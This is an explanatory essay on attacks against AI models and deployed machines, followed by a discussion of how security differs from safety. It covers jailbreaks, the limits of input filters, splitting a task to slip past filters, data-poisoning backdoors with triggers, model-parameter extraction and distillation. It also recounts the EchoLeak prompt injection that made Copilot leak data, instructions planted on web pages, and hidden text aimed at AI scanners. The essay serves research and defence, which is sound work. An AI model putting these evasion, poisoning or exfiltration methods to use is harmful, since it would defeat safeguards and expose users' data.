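Jailbreaks work because a model learns to refuse from examples and doesn't always recognise a harmful request that looks different from them. A user might present the request as fiction or claim a professional reason for it, as GTG-1002's operators did. Plainly malicious requests sometimes succeed too. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 as a coding agent, without its extra safeguards, the model refused 90.3% of them.

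Developers therefore add filters that check a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic reports that it has found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which has such filters. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some harmless requests from honest users as well.

Better filters can reduce this cost, but there is a theoretical limit to what they can do. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient filter on prompts can work. An attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that any such filter will be unable to tell from harmless ones. In symbols, for every efficient filter F,

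Pr[F blocks a disguised harmful prompt] ≈ Pr[F blocks a harmless prompt].

A filter that stops 99% of the disguised prompts would then also stop about 99% of the harmless ones, and the service would be useless.

The intuition is that a model can do more computation than its filter. If a request is hidden in a puzzle that takes a minute of computing to solve, the model can solve it and recover the request, but a filter that has to check millions of messages using little computation on each cannot. A company could refuse anything that looks like a puzzle, but the theorem covers prompts that look ordinary to the filter.

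The result assumes that the filter is separate from the model and limited in the computation it can do. A filter as capable as the model would fall outside the result, but running it could cost as much as running the model. Proofs of this kind also normally assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve. Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist, but not that every commercial model is one of them. They also show that filtering a model's output is computationally intractable in one natural setting. They conclude that developers have to build judgement into the model rather than leave it to an outside filter.

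An attacker can get past many filters without cryptography by splitting up a task. Suppose an attack needs ten pieces of code, and honest programmers ask for each one every day. A filter that checks each request separately can't block the attacker's requests without also blocking the programmers'. This assumes that every piece has a common innocent use, that the attacker can put the pieces together, and that the filter doesn't take earlier requests into account. The last assumption is weaker if the provider monitors whole accounts over time. Sustained activity eventually exposed GTG-1002, for example. An attacker can respond by spreading the requests over many accounts or sending some of the requests to an open-weight model.

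### Data poisoning: 250 documents among millions

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data used to train a model. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The attacker adds documents that teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably miss the backdoor.

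In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in earlier work that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That assumption made large models seem safe, because an attacker would have to poison so much text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

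Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, a behaviour that is harmless in itself. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged, and successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

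The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Under the older assumption that an attacker must control 0.1% of that text, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models offset the dilution because they need fewer examples to learn. The clean text probably also did little to reverse the training, since it would rarely if ever contain the trigger.

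The team found the same pattern when they tested a more worrying behaviour during fine-tuning, a later stage of training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An attacker at this stage would have to get into a smaller and more closely supervised dataset, for example by working for a contractor that supplies it.

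It is less clear that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial model. Leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. An attacker can't be sure a developer will collect the pages or keep them after cleaning the data. Most importantly, the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor they planted, which made a model switch from English to German.

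Such training is one possible defence, and it mostly takes computing time. It is unknown how much a developer would need, because the backdoor faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text. Developers can also filter the data beforehand or search the finished model for hidden behaviour. The attacker has to commit to his documents before developers respond, which gives them an advantage they lack against prompt injection, but they have to find a few hundred documents among many millions.

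### Model extraction: copying parameters and copying abilities

A company that sells online access to a model keeps the parameters secret, but every answer reveals something about them. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) uses the term "model stealing" for trying to reconstruct a model from its answers. The attacker is a customer who can send many questions and record the replies. He may want the parameters, or only a model that can do the same things.

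Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, copied parameters. They describe their attack as the first to extract precise, nontrivial information from commercial language models such as ChatGPT that outsiders can only query. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of *d* numbers, *h*, by a large table of parameters, *W*, to get a score for every possible next token:

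scores = *W* · *h*

The model computes tens of thousands of scores from only *d* numbers, so the scores can vary in only *d* independent ways. An attacker who collects enough lists of scores can work out *d* and then reconstruct *W*, except for some changes of coordinates that don't affect the model's output.

For less than $20, the team recovered this entire layer from two small OpenAI models and found that *d* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They estimated that recovering the same layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. This was only the last of many layers, so it could not run as a working model by itself. A provider can make the attack harder by returning less detailed scores, but honest developers who use the scores would also lose that detail.

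An attacker can copy a model's abilities without mathematics of this kind by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model to imitate them. Developers use the same method, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The copy has different parameters and may be worse than the original, but unlike a single stolen layer, it is a working model. The attacker can also run it without the original provider's filters or monitoring.

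Distillation, like a task split into pieces, is difficult to block because each question may be one an ordinary customer would ask, and only the whole collection is suspicious. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 screens for distillation along with hacking and other sensitive subjects. When it flags a request, the service can refuse or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, so a customer whose request it flags by mistake gets no answer, or one from a less capable model.

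## Field records: attacks on deployed vehicles, robots and AI services

Criminals, armies and vandals attack machines and AI services in everyday use, and records of these attacks show how closely they resemble those in laboratory papers. Real attacks are easily confused with demonstrations, in which researchers break into a real product and report the flaw. A demonstration proves that a product had a weakness, but not that anyone exploited it to do harm.

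### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

The best-documented attacks on machines that navigate target their satellite receivers. Attackers use spoofing, which Humphreys's laboratory tried on a drone and a yacht, and jamming, which drowns out the satellites' weak signals with radio noise. Armies use both against drones and guided weapons, and the interference also reaches civil aircraft and ships. Military forces are the largest source of deliberate, debilitating interference with civil aviation, according to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026).

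IATA, the airlines' trade association, counts signal losses using data that aircraft record automatically, so its figures don't depend on pilots filing reports.

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 (from August) | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate doubled over this period but hardly rose in 2025. In *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, a late 2026 presentation for IATA, Careen puts the increase in signal-loss events since 2023 at 60%, while the table shows a 43% increase between 2023 and 2025. The rate may have risen again since 2025, and Careen may also have counted events without adjusting for the number of flights.

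These figures probably reflect jamming better than spoofing, because a spoofed receiver can keep reporting a position. IATA is still developing a way to count spoofing in the same data. It considers spoofing the greater danger because pilots may not notice it. Reported spoofing incidents rose 193% between 2023 and 2025 and reported jamming incidents rose 67%, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). Some of the increase may come from pilots getting better at recognising and reporting both.

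Much of the current interference is around the Persian Gulf. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz affects up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation. RTÉ reports that more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors had experienced suspected spoofing by March 2026. Interference has also spread far from wars. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) reports that suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby on 9 November. *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (IATA and ALTA, 2026) reports that signal losses have increased significantly in Latin America and the Caribbean since September 2025.

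Losing GPS seldom puts an airliner in immediate danger, because its crew can navigate by ground beacons, motion sensors and instructions from air traffic control. But interference makes their work harder, because false positions can trigger warnings to pull up when there is no terrain ahead, and receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover. In 2022, spoofing around Dallas delayed more than 230 departures, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In July, EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, added standard phrases for pilots and controllers to its guidance on such interference.

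The attack works on the radio receiver, whatever software uses the position afterwards, and requires no AI on either side. A small autonomous drone would be affected by the same interference and usually has fewer other ways to determine its position than an airliner.

### Hijacked cars, robots and vacuum cleaners

An attacker can also take over a machine through its network connection, without deceiving any sensor. In the best-known demonstration, in July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a Wired journalist, who had agreed to the test, drove it on a highway. The researchers got in through the internet-connected entertainment system and used it to send commands to the systems that move the car. They cut the transmission on the highway and later disabled the brakes at low speed. Fiat Chrysler then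 recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

The Jeep had no self-driving software, and the researchers exploited ordinary software flaws. A driverless car with similar flaws could be more dangerous, because a passenger in the back seat has even less chance of stopping it.

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a comparable flaw in four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The robots received their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth, protected by a built-in key that was the same on every robot, and they could run text from those settings as a command. Anyone nearby who knew the key could take full control of a robot and use it to infect others within range. This too was a demonstration, and nobody has publicly reported a criminal attack using the flaw.

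In 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities and shouted racist abuse at the owners through the speakers. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. Researchers had already shown that the PIN protecting the camera was easy to bypass, because only the phone app checked it.

In early 2026, a hobbyist, Sammy Azdoufal, came across a broader flaw while trying to steer his own DJI vacuum with a game controller. DJI's servers also gave him access to about 7,000 vacuums belonging to other people. He made the problem public instead of exploiting it. Both the Ecovacs and DJI flaws were in how the company checked who was allowed to use a machine, not in how the machine perceived the room.

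### Robotaxis, traffic cones and missing patches

People have stopped robotaxis with cheaper methods than lasers. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and the cars did not move until someone removed the cones. In February 2024, a crowd in the city's Chinatown set a Waymo car on fire, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025.

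The cone is a simple attack on perception. The car detects an object where there should be none and stops, as a cautious designer would want. The activists didn't need to know which model the car used, and they could see immediately whether the attack had worked.

There is no publicly documented case of an adversarial patch being used on a public road to cause harm. One reason may be that making the whole car fail is hard. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a model miss its target more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the complete driving system. The motive is also weak. A thief would gain little from making a car misread a speed limit, and someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can remove the sign, which would also endanger human drivers.

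### EchoLeak and instructions planted on the web

Attackers can exploit AI assistants' access to private files. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's email and documents. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. If they later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and place confidential data in the web address of an image. Loading the image then sent the data to the attacker.

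The EchoLeak researchers got past several of Microsoft's defences, including a filter for injected instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. The research showed that attackers could use prompt injection to steal data from a widely used product, but not that criminals had done so.

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions planted for AI models. They confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most came from a few templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Their purposes included detecting bots, protecting a site's content and improving someone's reputation. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text.

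Google reached a similar conclusion after searching an archive of public web pages. It found many pranks and attempts to promote businesses, but few attempts to steal data, and those were cruder than the attacks in research papers. Malicious injections still increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google began its search with well-known phrases and left out most social media, so it may have missed more original attacks.

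Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, takes a more alarming view and describes these attacks as "actively weaponized". In December 2025 it reported a scam page that contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review advertisements, but it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed reviewer. Of the attacks it detected, 14.2% asked for data to be destroyed, though this figure doesn't measure whether any was. Some of these requests were on personal websites and may have been pranks or protests against AI companies that collect web pages.

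### Malicious add-ons and compromised suppliers

Criminals have had more success with the software around the models. OpenClaw is an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer, and users can add features by installing packages called skills. According to Google, attackers ran a campaign in early 2026 that distributed malicious packages disguised as skills, with hidden routines that could run code on the user's computer. Google does not say how many victims there were. OpenClaw's public marketplace now scans every skill before approving it.

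Developers use LiteLLM to connect their programs to models from several companies, so it often handles the access keys for all of them. In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM and other developer tools, including a widely used vulnerability scanner. The group planted a program that stole cloud keys and other credentials from the systems developers use to build software, then made money from the credentials by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. Mandiant responded to many intrusions connected with the campaign.

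This was a supply-chain attack, in which the intruder compromises a supplier to reach its customers. TeamPCP didn't have to deceive a language model. Google concluded in May that attackers were relying on traditional supply-chain tactics and had not made a breakthrough against the security of leading models themselves.

TeamPCP later attacked AI tools more directly. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, the group planted configuration files that pushed coding assistants into running its scripts. It also hid text in code comments to make AI security scanners fail or skip the malicious part. This second method is prompt injection, used in a real criminal campaign. Google's findings, as Mitchell reports them, show that the group tried prompt injection, but not how often it worked.

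### Stolen accounts and stolen models

Attackers steal access to powerful AI models to avoid paying to run them. Mitchell reports that underground prices for stolen access to Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools more than doubled on average in 2026. Programs that steal passwords from browsers now also look for the settings files of coding assistants, which may contain access keys in plain text.

In one intrusion, the attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to enter a company's cloud account. He switched on its AI services, set up computers to run models and asked the cloud provider for permission to use more graphics processors. The company would normally have to pay for the services and computers he used. He could also use the models for further attacks, and the model provider would see that activity under the company's account.

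Other attackers exploit free trials. Google saw a China-linked group try to use a public script that signs up for premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Another China-linked group used software to spread its requests across many accounts, so banning one account does little to stop it.

Attackers also steal AI models. Mandiant investigated a case where intruders stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation, then threatened to publish them unless it paid a ransom. Unlike Carlini's team, they didn't need to reconstruct anything from the model's answers.

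### Copying commercial models through their answers

People now copy AI models' abilities on a large scale by collecting their answers. In February 2026 Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which it normally only summarizes. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google attributed the copying it had seen to companies and researchers around the world. It had seen no direct attacks on leading models by the state-linked hacking groups it tracked in 2025.

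By September, some campaigns against Google's models exceeded 100 million prompts, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The February figure describes one campaign and the September figure the largest, so the thousandfold difference between them doesn't measure growth in copying.

Also in September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies traced the campaigns back to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of them. Anthropic had earlier accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to Just Security, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax alone. One proxy network ran over 20,000 fraudulent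 accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with unrelated ones to make them harder to detect. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* reports that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected its requests to that model within 24 hours.

These are accusations, and much of the evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused. Distillation is a normal technique, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate. The agencies accept this but object to the fake accounts, the proxies and the attempts to bypass providers' controls. Google treats unauthorised copying as intellectual property theft and a breach of its terms of service, which is a different kind of wrong from breaking into a computer system.

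Copying closed models through distillation could still help ordinary attackers. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking is based on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. If distillation helped these companies catch up, it also shortened the time before criminals could run a comparable model without safeguards. The accusations don't establish how much of the companies' progress came from distillation.

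### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many laboratory attacks optimise an input against a model. The attacker computes a gradient, which measures how much each small change to the input would change the model's output, and uses it to search for the best combination of changes. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that real attackers use simple tactics instead. A broader claim is that they rely mostly on stolen credentials, radio interference and ordinary software flaws.

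The team found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database. It also examined data from a security company's AI phishing website detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found tricks that had been known for decades.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" argues that cost largely explains why attackers prefer simple methods. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers seldom consider cost. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them, and only three of those 88 papers gave a cost in money.

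Later evidence mostly supports the broader claim for vehicles and robots, but less clearly for generative systems:

| Target | Researchers' demonstrations | Malicious or unauthorised use |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | A drone and a yacht led astray | Widespread jamming and spoofing |
| Road signs | Stickers and posters that fool some models and cars | No documented use of adversarial patches |
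| Home and mobile robots | Flaws in Unitree robots and DJI vacuums | Ecovacs vacuums hijacked |
| AI assistants and scanners | Data theft with EchoLeak | Crude injections on websites; TeamPCP's hidden text |
| Commercial models | One layer recovered through queries | Mass copying of answers; theft of a model |

Prompt injection and distillation have moved from research papers into real attacks, mostly in simple forms. Of the prompt injections that Unit 42 classified, 85.2% used social engineering, such as claiming special authority. Attackers who copy a model through distillation send it an enormous number of queries, and the hard part is hiding who is sending them.

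Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could make random changes to a file and keep those that best deceive the detector. One person may already have done something similar, uploading many slightly different versions of the HONESTCUE malware to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Google thinks the aim may have been to test them against antivirus software. The claim that attackers don't compute gradients could therefore be true even if some optimise their attacks by trial and error.

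Repeated claims can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese for this rather than reporting an independent search.

### Could the missing attacks have gone unnoticed?

The main objection to the claim is that optimised attacks may have gone unrecognised. If a sticker on a road sign makes a car misread it, the car appears to have malfunctioned, and the sticker may look like graffiti. Even radio interference can escape investigators. GAO found that the US aviation regulator lacks real-time monitoring and investigates only after someone reports a problem.

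Apruzzese's phishing data has a similar gap. The researchers looked at 9,000 pages about which the detector was uncertain, so they could have missed well-optimised pages that the detector confidently classified as harmless. But an attacker who stops as soon as a page gets through would often end up near the borderline, and so within the sample. The researchers acknowledged that they could not yet prove their claim.

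The more likely someone is to recognise an attack, the stronger the lack of reports is as evidence that none happened. Suppose there had been 50 attacks with adversarial patches on public roads. If each had a 10% chance of becoming public, the probability that none did would be about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). If the chance was 1%, the probability would be about 61%. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks that cause visible crashes, but weak evidence against a few inconspicuous experiments.

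Incident databases alone can't establish which attacks on deployed AI systems have occurred. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 12 real-world attacks in the AI Incident Database that were missing from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. The example it describes, Tek Fog, was supposedly an app for spreading propaganda, so it would have been an attack using AI rather than an adversarial example. The Wire, the Indian news site that reported on Tek Fog, took the story down in October 2022 to review it.

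Robotaxi companies have better data because their cars record what the cameras see and how the software responds. They could search these recordings for altered signs that a car misread and publish the results, even if they find none.

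## Definitions: what makes a matter one of security or of safety

Suppose a robotaxi company finds in its recordings that a car misread an altered sign. It could give the case to its safety engineers or its security team. The two groups would ask different questions and might propose different fixes. Researchers and standards bodies classify such cases by whether someone meant to cause harm, which way the harm travelled, or what was lost.

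### Intent, direction and loss

The intent test classifies attacks as security matters and accidents as safety matters. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin et al.) defines AI safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain. It defines AI security as the system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

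Intent is sometimes unclear. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that some people give a model hostile inputs only out of curiosity or for fun. They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting offensive messages in 2016.

The direction test treats harm done by the system as a safety matter and harm done to it as a security matter, regardless of motive. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* credits this version to the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby and warns that the definition is incomplete, because one incident can involve harm in both directions. For example, an attacker who disables a train's brakes harms the train's control system, and the train then harms its passengers.

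The third test is the kind of loss. According to *ISO 25010*, a guide to an international standard for software quality, a safe product avoids endangering life, health, property or the environment. Security specialists usually think of losses of confidentiality (someone reads a secret), integrity (data or software changes without permission) and availability (a service stops working).

These lists don't separate the two fields cleanly. The definition of integrity in *ISO 25010* includes unauthorised changes that result from computer error, so a fault that scrambles a customer database is a security loss even though nobody attacked it. Security engineers also try to prevent deaths. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020), which examines the diagnostic and update systems of cars, excludes design errors and random hardware failures, as a pure security analysis would,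 but the first loss it lists is death or injury.

The loss test has also become less useful as researchers have widened "AI safety" to cover so many harms that nearly every successful attack could count as a safety matter. In safety science, a system is safe if its risk of harming health, property or the environment is acceptable, though not necessarily zero. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers now also count systemic injustice, threats to human existence and milder harms to mental wellbeing as safety matters.

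### Two questions in one grid

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, treated intent and direction as separate questions. SEMA stands for system–environment and malicious–accidental. They used the framework to compare what engineers in power grids, nuclear power generation and telecommunications meant by "safety" and "security", and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the three fields.

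A simplified version of the grid, with examples from AI, shows where the two tests conflict:

| | Accidental | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the system to its surroundings | A driverless car fails to detect a cyclist | A criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network |
| Harm from the surroundings to the system | A flood destroys the servers that run a model | A thief steals a model's parameters |

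Both tests make the cyclist a safety matter and the theft a security matter, but they conflict on the flood and the hospital. The flood is a safety matter by intent and a security matter by direction, while the hospital is a security matter by intent and a safety matter by direction. Much of the argument over whether AI-assisted hacking belongs to AI safety is a disagreement about how to classify cases like the hospital.

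Translation adds to the confusion. The French summary of a book by Bieder and Pettersen Gould, *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, uses *sécurité* for safety and *sûreté* for security. But a glossary from the French publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur makes an exception for nuclear power, where *sûreté* means safety. Chinese and Russian each have one word for both. Qi and colleagues report that this mattered when the United States considered sharing nuclear expertise with other countries. It could often share methods for preventing accidents, but sharing those for stopping attackers might have exposed weaknesses in its own systems. The two sides therefore had to specify which kind of knowledge they meant.

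### One closed road, three causes

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* describes the separate standards that carmakers have for different causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning protection against faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, because the software can't handle a situation or someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity from a car's design to its disposal, and UN regulation R155 also covers how carmakers manage cybersecurity.

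Suppose a driverless car enters a road closed for repairs and endangers the workers. Its software may have failed to recognize the closure. Someone may have altered the sign so that the car would misread it. Or an intruder may have used AI to take over the operator's servers and send the car a false map.

| Cause | Intent test | Direction test | Loss test | Likely standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
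| The software misjudged the closure | Safety | Safety | Safety | ISO 21448 |
| Someone altered the sign | Security | Security, then safety | Safety, and arguably security | Disputable |
| An intruder took over the servers | Security | Security, then safety | Both | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The misjudged closure is a safety matter on every test. The server intrusion is a security failure on every test, and on two of them it is also a safety failure because the car endangered people. The intruder's use of AI may make the attack cheaper or more likely, but the operator would classify the same intrusion by an unaided person in the same way.

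The tests give the most conflicting results for the altered sign. Nobody entered the car's computers, read its data or changed its software, so on a strict reading of the loss test, the only loss is the danger to the workers. Qi and colleagues would also count a loss of integrity, because the attacker manipulated the model's input to make it malfunction. If a storm had bent the sign and produced almost the same camera image, the intent test would make this a safety matter, even though the car made the same mistake.

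Both teams might suggest the same fix, such as checking the sign against nearby cones and an up-to-date list of closures. But the security team would also have to ask what the attacker would do next, because an attacker, unlike a storm, could look for a road that is missing from the list.

### An opponent who adapts

A safety engineer can often learn how dangerous a fault is by counting how often it occurs. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars passes 1,000 road closures a day, and a certain combination of glare and sign angle makes the software misread one in a million. The company can expect about one such error every 1,000 days. But if an attacker learns to recreate the combination with a lamp, every car that passes may make the error. The one-in-a-million rate measures how often the combination occurs by chance, so it is of little use for estimating the risk from an attacker.

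The same problem affects a car's internal network. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) considers a headlamp system that depends on such a network. A safety analysis treats the network's failure as very rare, but an intruder with access to the network can easily cause it.

Backup systems also protect less well against an attacker. If two sensors each miss one closure in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same closure only once in a million, but an attacker can try to deceive both at once. *Safety Versus Security*, an article about nuclear plants, makes a similar contrast. Safety analysts typically start from an equipment failure, a natural disaster or a human error. They do consider events that damage several systems together, such as earthquakes, but nobody chooses which systems an earthquake damages. Security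 analysts assume that an intelligent opponent will change the system and that their defences can't entirely stop that opponent.

Qi and colleagues describe the difference as one between two mathematical problems. In simplified form, a developer who wants to reduce accidents chooses a model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss over the situations x that the model will meet:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x) ]

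A developer who expects an attacker assumes that the attacker will make the most damaging change δ to each situation:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ]

L measures how bad the result is, and E is the average over situations. The maximum covers only the changes the threat model allows, such as stickers of a certain size. Without this limit, the second problem would be pointless, because an attacker who could change anything would always win.

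This is why security researchers may reject a defence after a single successful attack, while safety engineers can accept a small failure rate. A developer who thinks only about averages may miss a weakness that an attacker can use every time. But thinking only about the worst case may lead a developer to discard a simple measure that a determined attacker could get around, even if it would prevent many accidents. Failure rates are still useful for assessing defences against attackers if the tester specifies the kind of attacker. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, for example, the rate was very low for a fixed set of attacks and very high for a strong automated attacker.

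### The case for a clear boundary

The best argument for keeping security and safety apart is that they need different tools, even for what looks like the same job. Lin and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sends Bob a message and wants him to know if it changes on the way. If she worries about noise on the line, she can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his result differs from Alice's, he knows something has changed. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one random corruption in four billion.

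But the checksum is useless against Eve, who intercepts the message, rewrites it and calculates a new checksum to match. To detect her changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. If a company records only that its messages have "integrity protection", a manager can't tell whether the company is protected against Eve.

Lin and colleagues think the same confusion can misdirect money and laws. A funder who wants to prevent attacks may end up paying for research on accidents. Safety rules tend to require testing before release, while security rules tend to require cybersecurity standards and plans for responding to incidents. The distinction may also affect liability. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company could be liable if it released a model with no safeguards and the model caused harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user had deliberately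 bypassed the safeguards, a court might decide that the company had not caused the harm.

Lin and colleagues trace the broad meaning of "AI safety" to debates about superintelligence from the mid-2000s onwards. Participants wanted to protect humanity from powerful AI systems and paid less attention to whether human attackers were involved. Lin and colleagues accept this meaning in public discussion and high-level policy but object to it in technical work, where the distinction between safety and security affects choices such as whether to use a checksum or a secret key.

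### The case for managing both together

Qi and colleagues also distinguish safety from security, and they worry that people who write rules for one will forget the other. They cite medical devices, whose US makers already had to follow a risk-management process for safety, but the regulator still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on the subject in 2022. If researchers call for "AI safety" rules and mean them to cover attacks, a legislator who uses the narrow definition may leave attacks out.

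A safety argument can also fail because of a security flaw. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* describes a hypothetical carmaker that has shown how its self-driving system handles every hazard its engineers identified. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and installs an update that changes how the car perceives objects. The carmaker's evidence no longer applies, because the car now runs different software. Reviewers who ask only whether the list of hazards is complete may never look at the update system.

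Sometimes a measure that improves security reduces safety, or the reverse. Developers can train a model on adversarial examples to make it harder to deceive, but this often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. A self-driving car trained this way might be fooled less often by altered signs but misread more normal ones. If separate teams handle security and safety, neither is well placed to decide how many extra accidents are worth accepting to prevent a given number of attacks.

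A single process can assess both accidents and attacks because they have a similar logical structure. *Railway Safety and Security* (Schnieder, Schnieder and Stander, 2017) sets out the official definitions in both fields as chains of cause and effect, and finds that the two chains have the same form. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, also covers both, but under separate headings, "safe" and "secure and resilient". It recommends that AI safety work draw on fields such as transport and healthcare, and refers people working on AI security to NIST's cybersecurity framework.

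Lin and colleagues also want joint management, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. It is probably most practical to analyse accidents and attacks separately and then make decisions about them together. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* describes such a framework by Johnson and Kelly, in which safety and security teams work fairly independently but exchange information in an organised way.

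### Misuse: an attacker, but no attack on the model

The definitions work less well when someone uses a model to attack somebody else. GTG-1002's operators, for example, used Claude to break into other organisations. Their intent was hostile, so this is a security matter under the intent test. Under the direction test, the answer depends on which system we mean. It was a security matter for the victims, because the harm came from outside, but a safety matter for Anthropic, because its own system harmed the outside world.

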